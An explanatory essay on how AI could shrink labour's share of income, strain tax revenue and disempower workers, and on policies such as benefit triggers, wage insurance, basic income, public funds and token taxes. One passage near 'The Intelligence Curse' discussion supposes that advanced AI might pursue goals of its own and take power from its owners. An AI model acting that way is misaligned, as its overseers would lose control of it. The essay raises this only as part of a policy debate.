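When AI raises output but lowers the labour share, workers can end up richer or poorer, depending on which change is larger. Imagine an economy of 100 households that produces $10 million a year. Workers receive 60% of it, so each household earns $60,000 in pay. The other 40% goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, buildings and machines. Fifty households own no capital, forty own a fifth of it between them, and ten own the rest. The government takes 37% of pay and 19.6% of capital income, the average rates for the European Union in Bastani, Graetz and colleagues' *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026).

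Now suppose the labour share falls to 45%. The table shows each household's income before tax.

| | Before | Output up 8% | Output up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household with no capital | $60,000 | $48,600 | $67,500 |
| Household with some capital | $80,000 | $78,300 | $108,750 |
| Household with a lot of capital | $380,000 | $523,800 | $727,500 |
| Tax revenue | $3.00 million | $2.96 million | $4.11 million |

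If labour's share of output falls from 60% to 45% and output grows by 8%, pay falls by 19% and the richest households gain 38%. If output grows by 50%, everyone gains, but the richest gain far more. Total pay stays the same if output grows by a third, since 45% of 133 is the same as 60% of 100. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030 is almost exactly at that point, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI. Average pay per job rises in that scenario only because fewer people have jobs.

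Equal pay is the least realistic part of the example. In the same scenario, pay falls in cognitive occupations and rises in the others, so an electrician who owns no shares could end up better off than an accountant who owns some. Owners also gain less than it appears, because they have to spend part of their income replacing worn-out equipment, and AI chips need replacing much sooner than office buildings do.

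### What cheaper services are worth

The dollar figures in the table are adjusted for changes in average prices, so they already include the effect of lower prices. But households buy different things. A small business owner who spends heavily on software, bookkeeping and legal advice would do better than the table suggests. A tenant who spends half their income on rent would do worse, particularly if richer owners bid up the price of land.

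The largest gains may go to people who couldn't afford a service before. If someone facing eviction can get good legal advice for a dollar, economic statistics record only a dollar of spending, even if the advice saves that person's home. In care, AI could make diagnoses and answers to questions about medicines very cheap, but help with washing and dressing would cost more if carers' pay rose with that of other manual workers.

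A smaller share of a larger economy can leave people better off. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that the median American household's income, after inflation, was 39% higher in 2024 than in 1984, while the labour share fell. That rise took 40 years, however, and in the example with 8% growth, the economy would have to grow much more before pay recovered.

### The recorded fall in labour's share

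Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the share is on course for its first year below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). A second official measure, which covers only businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work, also reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The level depends on the definition, so neither figure shows that the United States has already gone most of the way from 60% to 45%.

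Most of the fall in the labour share came before AI could have caused it. On the second measure, the share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (Jayakumar, 2026) reports that the economist Loukas Karabarbounis found the labour share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression by 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites another economist, Gregory Daco, who thinks recent productivity gains also predate AI.

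Economists have proposed many other causes. Axios lists weaker unions, globalisation and outsourcing, which all make it easier for companies to hold down pay. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) adds the growth of a few dominant companies and the wider gap between what firms charge and what production costs them. The paper found that the labour share had fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. The fall happened within industries rather than through a shift towards industries that employ few people, and it followed much the same course as in recoveries before 2000, when the share eventually rose again. Jared Bernstein, an economist who worked in the Biden administration, doubts that it will this time. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, he cites figures showing that hourly wages have risen 3% after inflation since the end of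 2019, while profits have risen 50%.

Tax rules explain part of the fall in the labour share. Many doctors, lawyers and consultants own the firms they work in, and since a 1986 tax reform they have had good reason to take their earnings as profits rather than wages. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, attribute a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to this change. Pay in company shares has a similar effect, because some of the gain counts as capital income (Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026)).

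Owners receive only part of the half of income that doesn't go to workers. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York, divides up each dollar of gross income in the second quarter of 2026. Pay and benefits took 50.4 cents, and after-tax profits, interest and rents took nearly 17. About 17 more covered wear and tear on buildings and equipment, about 10 went in taxes, and the self-employed earned 6.7. Excluding taxes and wear and tear, pay made up 68.3% of income, close to its level in the late 1940s but below the 75% of the 1970s. The owners' share rose from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%, with the largest jump in 2020 and 2021. On this measure too, income has shifted from labour to capital, though much less than the headlines suggest.

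S&P Global (2026) nevertheless describes AI as a leading cause of the fall in the labour share since the pandemic, because companies are spending heavily on data centres and the returns go mainly to shareholders. That could explain some of the recent rise in profits. But AI can't yet have reduced the labour share much by taking over people's work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that it had a part in only 1.4% of US work in mid-2026. Even if people had earned nothing for that work, the labour share would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

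Critics of the wider forecast think labour's share of income won't collapse. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, points out that the share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023 and that displaced workers usually found new occupations. This is good evidence about machines that leave plenty of other work for people, but we can infer little from it about AI that could do the new jobs too.

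### Why public revenue depends on wages

In the example economy, the government collects less tax after output grows by 8%, because it taxes pay at 37% but capital income at only about half that rate. If output grows by 50%, revenue rises by 37%. In both cases, revenue falls from 30% of output to 27.4%, which matters if people expect public services to improve as the country gets richer.

The US federal government gets about three-quarters of its revenue from workers, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in 36% and individual income taxes 49%, and about four-fifths of the income tax comes from wages and retirement income. Payroll taxes pay for pensions and health care, so if AI replaced workers, there would be less money for the programmes those workers then needed, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes. If pay fell by 19%,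 a previously balanced pension scheme would collect 81 cents for every dollar it owed. The government would then have to cut pensions, borrow, or find the money elsewhere. Where pensions rise and fall with wages, pensioners would automatically bear some of the loss.

Bastani and colleagues model these effects for the European Union. With tax rates unchanged, and other spending and revenue growing in line with the economy, their equation for the budget is

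change in deficit = 1.196 × change in public services' share − 0.174 × change in labour share

with everything measured in percentage points of output. The 0.174 is the gap between the tax rates on pay and capital. The first number is above 1 because a larger public sector leaves less private spending for the government to tax. If the labour share fell by 15 points and public services kept the same share of the economy, the deficit would grow by 2.6% of output. Ten years of extra borrowing on that scale would add roughly a quarter of a year's output to the national debt, before interest.

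The main scenario is milder. Machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, wages by 2.8% and capital income by 23%.

| Public services | Growth in services | Change in deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | −1.54 points |
| As much as the budget allows | 7.3% | None |
| In line with demand | 11.3% | +0.87 points |

The deficit increase in the last row is about two-thirds as large as the one the EU expects from the ageing of its population between 2022 and 2070. A government could balance its budget by freezing services such as schools and hospitals, but they would then stay the same while private consumption grew by 17%. If public services automate as fast as the private sector, the deficit still grows, and by slightly more (0.92 points), because the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital and people want more services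 as the economy grows.

The results vary considerably between countries. The deficit grows by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the tax gap between pay and capital is 29 points, and by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is 7 points.

Bastani and colleagues leave out unemployment and interest on existing debt, either of which could outweigh everything in the table. Growth shrinks existing debt relative to output. A government that owes a year's output would owe two-thirds of a year's output after 50% growth, or 93% after 8% growth. But if AI companies' demand for money raised interest rates by one percentage point, a government with that much debt would eventually pay about as much in extra interest as the 0.87 points in the main scenario.

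Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a later stage, in which taxes on consumption would also raise little revenue. AI systems might run whole companies and reinvest almost everything they earned in data centres and power plants. These companies would pay little in wages and have hardly any taxable profit, and people would consume little of their output, so a large part of the economy could grow almost untaxed.

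### Countries that own little of the AI industry

So far we have assumed that the owners live in the same country as the workers. Suppose instead that foreigners own all the new capital and pay no tax on it where the work is done.

| | Output up 8% | Output up 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic output | $10.8 million | $15 million |
| Paid to foreign owners | $1.94 million | $4.25 million |
| Left for residents | $8.86 million (down 11%) | $10.75 million (up 7.5%) |
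| Tax revenue | $2.58 million (down 14%) | $3.28 million (up 9%) |

With 8% growth, the country's residents become poorer even though the country produces more. Bastani and colleagues find the same problem in their model. If foreign investors provide all the extra capital, the deficit rises even when the government freezes public services, because money paid abroad escapes consumption taxes and often capital taxes as well.

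Five American companies owned most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so most countries' situation would be closer to the one in this table than to the one in the first. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a few firms in rich countries already capture most of the value from AI, while poorer countries supply minerals and badly paid data work. Countries that sell office services abroad, such as call centres and bookkeeping, could also lose their foreign customers to AI. The US government could tax its AI companies and share the proceeds among Americans, but a call-centre worker in Manila would have no claim on that money.

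Foreign owners can take a large share only if AI stays expensive. If competition or open-weight models brought its price close to the running cost, most of the benefit would go to the people and firms that used it, wherever they were. Poor countries have the fewest doctors, lawyers and engineers per person, so they might gain the most from cheap expertise. A government can also tax AI income without hosting the data centres. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), tax revenue holds steady as computing moves offshore if the tax applies to value recognised in the customer's country. This result follows from defining the tax that way, and tax authorities would still have to measure the value.

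### When states and companies no longer need workers

Redistribution could make up for lost pay, but only if those in power chose it, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that they would have less reason to do so. Governments now benefit from spending on education and health because healthy, educated people work and pay tax. Once AI supplies the revenue, spending on schools brings no such return. Drago and Laine compare this with states that live on oil, and predict that powerful organisations "will lose their incentives to invest in people". Workers would also lose their strongest means of protest, since a strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago expected the outcome to become permanent within one to five years of AI overtaking people at most economic activity.

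Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't function without human participation. AI could change this without anyone intending harm. A company that waits for people to approve each decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. A government that uses AI for administration and security needs less cooperation from its citizens. These effects reinforce each other, because companies that earn more from AI can spend more on shaping the laws that govern it.

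In the example economy, taxes on pay provide 74% of the government's revenue when the labour share is 60% and still provide 61% when it is 45%, so the government would be foolish to neglect its workers in either case. At a labour share of 10%, they would provide 17%. The argument is therefore much more relevant to a world in which AI can do nearly everything than to any of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030.

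Oil states are the obvious test of the argument, but they support only part of it. Qatar collects no income tax from its citizens, yet it gives them free schooling and health care. But they can't vote out their ruler, and the migrants who do most of the work receive far less. Norway also became rich from oil but has remained a democracy with good public services. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and its government still depends on people who work and pay tax, so it has never faced the situation Drago and Laine describe. Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that it didn't. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that it had since about 1980. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* says the danger is greatest in countries that are already less democratic,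 which seems right.

Pensioners are better evidence against the argument. Most of them do no paid work, but pensions are among the largest items of public spending in rich democracies, and politicians are reluctant to cut them. Votes evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But workers who expect to retire also support pensioners, and elections are secure partly because officials and soldiers can refuse to help a government that ignores the result. If AI could replace these officials and soldiers, votes would offer less protection.

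Owning shares would give people an income that didn't depend on their work. If all 100 households in the example owned equal amounts of capital, each would have $108,000 after 8% growth, up from $100,000, and the fall in the labour share would harm nobody. According to Bernstein, the poorer half of Americans own no shares. Ownership also depends on courts to enforce it, so it can't fully replace political power.

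Another reply is that AI companies will want as many customers as possible, so they have a reason to make AI cheap and widely available, but only to people who can pay. A different objection is that advanced AI might pursue goals of its own, unlike an oil field, which does nothing unless its owner drills. In that case, its owners could lose power along with everyone else. In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader complained that the series doesn't mention extinction. The authors replied that their case for technical safety research holds even if the worst outcome is a catastrophe short of extinction.

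### What work provides besides pay

Even a generous income might not replace everything people get from a job. *My last three years of work*, an essay by someone at Anthropic who expects AI to make work obsolete, lists social connection, status and meaning among the things work provides, along with political stability for society. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes also worried about what people would do once they no longer had to struggle for a living.

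Unemployment makes people unhappy, and lost income is only part of the reason. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed fewer books from the library, even after it stopped charging.

Retirement has a very different effect from unemployment. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed Germans as they retired. Those who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with their lives, although they were still not working. Those who had retired from a job reported little change. The researchers argue that unemployed people suffer from falling short of what society expects of them, and that nobody expects a pensioner to work. If so, people might cope much better with the end of work in general than with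 losing a job while their neighbours keep theirs.

People may not need to work very much to get the mental-health benefits of a job. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) analysed a survey that follows British households from year to year. When unemployed people took a job of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental-health problems fell by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further improvement. People whose health is already recovering may be more likely to find work, so the job itself might account for only part of that fall.

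Jobs also vary widely in how much meaning they offer. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, reviews the research and concludes that the link between work and meaning is much less clear than people assume, both among today's workers and through history. O'Neill and colleagues note that people in jobs that are easy to automate tend to be less satisfied with them, partly because the jobs are repetitive. Their data are from 2013, before AI could write or draw, so the finding may not hold for the jobs AI now threatens. Ober and Tasioulas, in *Work, Play, Reality*, hope that AI will take over degrading work and leave people with work they value for its own sake.

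In *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen predicts more leisure rather than mass unemployment, and thinks people will have so much meaning in their lives that they find it exhausting. He admits that AI has so far made him busier.

The German findings suggest that the transition could be harder on people than a world without work. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, most workers still have jobs in 2030, so those without work would be in the position of today's unemployed rather than pensioners. Replacing their lost pay would solve only part of the problem.

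## Policies proposed to prepare for the change

Forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2050, too widely for a government to sensibly plan around one year. It can compare how long each measure takes to set up with how much warning it is likely to get. Raising unemployment benefit takes a few months if the payment system can cope, while a public investment fund takes decades to grow. If a government had two years' warning of mass job losses, it could wait to raise benefits, but a fund started when the warning came would be almost empty when people needed it.

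According to Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, which presents a catalogue of proposals, governments have no plan for large-scale job displacement. Proposals differ on whether governments should act now, wait until an indicator reaches a set level, or prepare for several scenarios at once.

### Planning without a date

In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) published *We Must Act Now*, the best-known call for immediate action. Its supporters, who include sixteen Nobel laureates, ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to do more research and start building policies. Daron Acemoglu, whose projection of AI's productivity gains is among the lowest, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Ordinary benefits could probably handle those losses if they were spread evenly over the decade,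 but not if they all came in one year.

A government can justify some early spending without knowing when AGI will arrive. Suppose a faster benefit system costs $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of harm if mass unemployment arrived by 2039. It is worth building if the chance of mass unemployment by then is above 5%. The expert panel's answers imply a 20% chance that its members will agree by 2039 that AGI exists, so the system would break even if AGI led to mass unemployment in a quarter of those cases. The same reasoning counts against starting an expensive measure many years early.

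Scenario planning considers possible futures without assigning them probabilities. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe four possible paths for the United States over 30 years and consider how each would affect the federal budget.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
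|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

Even the first scenario would give the government less spare money than it seems to. On official projections, federal debt rises from 101% of output in 2026 to 175% in three decades. Faster growth cuts the latter figure by 39 percentage points, but 30 of those points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. If politicians let pensions and services keep up with the economy, most of the gain would disappear. Dynan and colleagues therefore see particular value in policies that work across several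 scenarios.

A stress test applies the same idea to one system at a time. In *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, the European think tank CFG calls on the EU to examine what would happen if AI could automate half of knowledge work within three to five years, including whether unemployment offices could cope if banks, administrators and professional firms all cut staff at once. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) describes 26 games with a similar purpose, in which participants faced an economic crisis caused by advanced AI and identified what governments would need to have ready.

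### A trigger worked through

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) proposes different policies for the United States depending on the level of unemployment. The company's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists the main proposals.

| US unemployment | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing, incentives to keep staff, wider access to investment accounts |
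| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, help for particular industries, relief for basic needs, incentives to displace staff gradually |
| Unprecedented | New taxes, and possibly a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shared equity |

Suppose a government used this approach in a law that automatically raised unemployment benefits once the three-month average unemployment rate reached 6%. If the rate rose steadily from 4% to 12% over two years and stayed there, the law would work as follows.

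| Event | Month | Unemployment by then |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 6% | 6 | 6% |
| Three-month average reaches 6% | 7 | 6.3% |
| Statisticians publish the average | 8 | 6.7% |
| Payments rise, if the system is ready | 9 | 7% |
| Payments rise, if the system takes 18 months to build | 26 | 12% |

The indicator adds only a couple of months' delay. Most of the risk of acting late comes from having nothing ready when the trigger is met, so a trigger can't replace early preparation. Anthropic therefore recommends better labour statistics and faster benefit systems whatever happens.

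Unemployment that AI didn't cause would also set off the trigger. US unemployment has passed 6% during or soon after every recession since 1974. Anthropic's 5% level would give even more false alarms, since unemployment never fell below it between 1974 and 1997. The law could exclude recessions by also requiring the economy to be growing by at least 3% a year, but recoveries would still set off the trigger. In 1984 output grew by about 7% while unemployment averaged 7.5%.

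A growth condition could also block help when workers most need it. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Output would be shrinking while employers replaced their staff, so the condition wouldn't be met.

The unemployment rate can fail to reflect any of the harm if wages fall instead of employment, as they do in Korinek and colleagues' model when wages adjust immediately. Anthropic suggests also tracking wages, underemployment, workforce participation and labour's share of income. A change in any one of these could trigger a law's measures, though each added indicator brings more false alarms.

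*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on company shares. Passing the law in advance has a political advantage, because the companies that would pay most may be much more powerful by the time the tax is due. But investors would pay less for those companies' shares as the index approached its threshold, and everyone affected would have a reason to dispute how officials calculated the index. A false alarm would also matter more if it triggered a permanent new tax, which is hard to undo, than if it raised unemployment benefits, which are useful in any recession. An automatic trigger therefore seems better suited to temporary support, with a vote required before any permanent measure.

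### Judging one policy against another

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies by how much power they give people, how well they protect welfare, how feasible they are and how well they hold up across scenarios. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, whose new institute publishes the essay as their own ideas rather than Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

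The criteria can conflict. A monthly payment raises welfare at once, but a later government could stop it more easily than it could take away shares that people own outright. A small shareholding, however, pays almost nothing at first. Any ranking of the policies therefore depends on how much weight the judges give to power relative to welfare, and to a mild disruption relative to a severe one.

A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It favours a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, supported by targeted industrial policy. The researchers used an automated system of several agents to compare many combinations of policy and scenario consistently, but the system's scores are weaker evidence than results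 from people who lived under a policy.

### Wage insurance and retraining

When someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one, wage insurance pays part of the difference. If an accountant on $60,000 became a carer on $40,000, insurance covering half the gap would add $10,000 a year, usually for a limited time. Unlike unemployment benefit, it rewards people for going back to work. Anthropic includes wage insurance in its response to 5% unemployment, and Litan proposes a related kind of cover in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

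The United States used to offer wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the researchers concluded that the scheme probably paid for itself.

A wider wage insurance scheme could still be fairly cheap. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9%, or about four million American jobs, in three and a half years. Paying $10,000 a year for two years to everyone who lost one of those jobs would cost around $22 billion a year, less than 0.1% of output. But wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find any job, and many people would be in that position in the extreme scenario.

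Retraining has a mixed record. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed American trials of programmes that train people for particular industries with the help of local employers, and found that several raised earnings by more than a tenth. These programmes select applicants carefully, so they may not work as well for millions of displaced office workers. The programmes typically cost thousands of dollars per person.

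AI may also become able to do the new job before the student finishes training for it. If the doubling time stayed at the 3.6 months reported in November, AI could finish tasks about 100 times longer at the end of a two-year course than at the start. Short courses for physical or licensed work are therefore a safer use of public money than long courses for office jobs.

### Cash transfers

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than a tenth of US output. A negative income tax pays the full amount only to people with no income and reduces the payment as income rises.

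In the earlier economy of 100 households, with output of $10 million and pay of $60,000 each, the costs of the two policies change differently as households lose their pay. Suppose the basic income is $30,000 per household. The negative income tax guarantees the same amount, but the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned and reaches zero at $60,000. The table assumes that output stays the same and that the households losing their pay own no capital.

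| Households that lose all their pay | Negative income tax | Basic income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | $3 million |
| 10 | $300,000 | $3 million |
| 25 | $750,000 | $3 million |

The basic income would use up all of the government's tax revenue before anyone lost a job. A government could recover much of that from people still in work, but only by raising their taxes first. The negative income tax costs little until pay falls, and then helps each affected household without depending on a national indicator. That makes it attractive when nobody knows when the change will come, which may be why DeepMind's researchers put it at the centre of their strategy.

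Payments fixed in dollars would shrink as a share of output in a fast-growing economy. If output doubled, a basic income that began at 10% of output would fall to 5%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) therefore considers linking payments to total output or the amount of capital. The paper warns that basic income is expensive and could reduce work and productivity, but says some form of it may become necessary if AI does nearly all labour.

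In the largest recent American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month, and their income excluding the transfer was roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower. The lost work matters today because somebody else has to do it or it goes undone. It would matter much less if AI could do it cheaply. But the trial can't show how people would respond to a permanent payment, or what would happen to rents if all their neighbours received one too.

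Recipients would also depend on future governments to keep paying, as pensioners do now. An essay from Epoch AI argues that such transfers could continue indefinitely, but accepts that people might want a stronger guarantee.

### Publicly held shares

Owning capital could provide that guarantee. A government could build a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on the public's behalf, or give shares directly to individuals. Either would bring people more income in scenarios where wages fall behind. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total capital income is about 80% higher than it would have been without AI, although part of the gain goes to the owners of newly built capital.

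The difficulty with a fund is its size. Suppose it received 1% of national output each year and earned 5% a year after inflation, in an economy growing by 2% a year. Once it was needed, it would pay out 4% of its value each year.

| Years of saving | Fund, as share of output | Yearly payment per US adult, at today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | About $500 |
| 30 | 47% | About $2,100 |

Norway's oil fund shows what a public fund can provide with more money and time. It received its first deposit in 1996 and is now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or over $10,000 per person. Few countries have that much oil, and none has yet found a comparable source of public revenue from AI.

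Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half. How well a public fund is protected from politicians depends on its payout rules.

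A tax paid in shares would build a public fund faster. In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year. If nobody sold these shares, the public would own about 22% of each company after ten years. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and founders might register new companies in countries without the tax. A government that depended on AI companies' profits might also be slower to regulate them.

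The United States has begun a much smaller scheme. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, at a cost of around $4 billion a year. At 5% growth after inflation, the deposit would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. Anthropic wants to widen eligibility and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. Allowing AI stakes would increase demand for Anthropic's own shares and expose families to larger losses if AI companies did worse than investors expected.

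### Taxes on capital and automation

Governments could also raise existing taxes on profits, dividends and capital gains. In the example economy with 8% growth, raising the tax on capital income from 19.6% to about 24% would return revenue to its original share of output. This would not require a new system for collecting taxes, and revenue from these taxes would grow as income shifted from workers to owners.

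Investors might respond to a tax on capital by building less or building elsewhere. That could hurt workers, since average pay in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario falls instead of rising if investors are much less willing to supply capital. A tax on land or on profits from market power would do less damage, because the supply of land wouldn't shrink and companies would still have a reason to sell.

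*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason to tax automation directly. Suppose a company saves $10,000 a year by replacing an employee with AI, but the lost wages reduce spending and cost ten local companies, including this one, $1,200 each in profit. The company gains $8,800 and the other nine lose $10,800 in total. If all ten companies each replace an employee, they all end up worse off. A tax of $10,800 per replaced employee would make each company take the others' losses into account. In the paper's model, only a tax of this kind fully solves the problem. Retraining and giving workers shares partly help, while a basic income or a tax on capital income leaves companies' incentives unchanged.

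The result depends on how much spending disappears. The money the company pays for AI, and any extra profit, goes to people who will spend or invest some of it. The comparison also leaves out administration and politics, and an employer can usually give another reason for a layoff.

Some proposals would slow the change itself. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) lists "brakes" as one of four types of policy. In July Guggenheim reported growing support among Democrats in the US Congress for a moratorium on data centres. A moratorium would give workers more time by keeping chips scarce and the price of AI labour high. But companies could still use data centres abroad, and everyone who would benefit from cheaper services would have to wait for them.

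### What a token tax would raise

A token tax is a charge on the sale of AI use. In March 2026, Irwin, Wu and Barez argued in *Token Taxes* that such taxes could effectively reduce the economic risks of AGI. Their conference paper, *Position* (2026), argues more modestly that researchers should prioritise studying them.

Under one proposed tax on tokens, an AI company would add a percentage, such as 10%, to the customer's bill and pass it to the government of the customer's country. Greece or Argentina could therefore collect the tax even if all the data centres were in the United States. Small AI companies would be exempt.

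Irwin and colleagues do not estimate the revenue. Suppose customers in one country buy $200 billion of tokens a year at an average price of $1 per million. The table compares a 10% tax with a fixed charge of ten cents per million tokens.

| Situation | 10% of the price | Ten cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Price falls fivefold, same use | $4 billion | $20 billion |
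| Price falls fivefold, use rises fivefold | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Half of use moves to self-hosted open-weight models | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Price falls fivefold and half of use moves | $2 billion | $10 billion |

Irwin and colleagues define the tax as a percentage, but when they compare it with a tax on computing operations, they say its revenue would hold steady as models became more efficient. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but a percentage tax would raise less if efficiency gains and competition lowered prices, unless customers bought enough extra tokens to make up for it.

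A fixed charge would weigh most heavily on the cheapest models, adding 10% to a price of $1 but 50% to a price of 20 cents. Developers could also reduce the charge by making each token cover more text. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same sentence, so Irwin and colleagues would set different rates.

The proposed exemption for business customers matters even more. The tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that bought AI to replace its accountants would pay no tax on it. If households bought a quarter of the tokens in the example, revenue would start at $5 billion instead of $20 billion. European value-added tax already works in much the same way, since consumers pay it on AI subscriptions and most businesses can reclaim it.

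Taxing businesses' tokens too would not come close to replacing taxes on pay. In the earlier example of reconciling accounts, an employee cost $180 and the AI used about $4 of tokens. At the average European rate of 37%, the employee's pay would bring in about $67 in tax, while a 10% token tax would bring in 40 cents. The government would recover some of the loss by taxing the company's higher profits, but raising the whole $67 from tokens would require a rate of almost 1,700%.

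At anything like that rate, large companies would run open-weight models on their own chips. That would leave no sale to tax, so Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and monitoring how owners use them. Moving the seller's data centre abroad wouldn't avoid the tax, but a company might avoid it by having its foreign office buy the tokens and send home the finished accounts.

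A percentage tax would be easier to enforce, because officials could check bills as they do for other sales taxes. To enforce a fixed charge, they would have to count tokens, including those used for reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues propose having cloud companies check the count, falling back on an average for each type of model, and inspecting the model itself only as a last resort. They concede that nobody has yet solved the first two steps.

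Small countries might also struggle to keep the tax. The United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed its digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues think a group such as the EU could resist that pressure better than a single country. They propose delaying the tax until AI profits become very large. The delay would protect young companies, but the tax would raise no money during the first wave of job losses.

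### If AI progress is slow

Several of these measures would be worth having even if human-level AI took until 2050 or never came. Better labour statistics and quicker benefit payments help in every recession. Wage insurance helps people who lose their jobs to trade or a factory closure, and industry training helps employers fill vacancies. CFG makes the same argument for stronger social protection in general.

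A negative income tax would cost more than those measures because it would also top up the wages of people who are poor today. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much a country wants to reduce poverty, with or without AI. A diversified public fund would still own useful assets, while one that held only AI companies could lose much of its value. A token tax would do little harm if AI spread slowly, but it would raise little money.

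A universal basic income is the measure that depends most on timing. If the United States started one in 2027 at $3.2 trillion a year and human-level AI arrived in 2050, it would spend about $74 trillion before the AI arrived. Designing the payment system and agreeing on the rules in advance would cost a tiny fraction of that, and would remove most of the delay in starting payments if the forecasts of an early arrival proved right.
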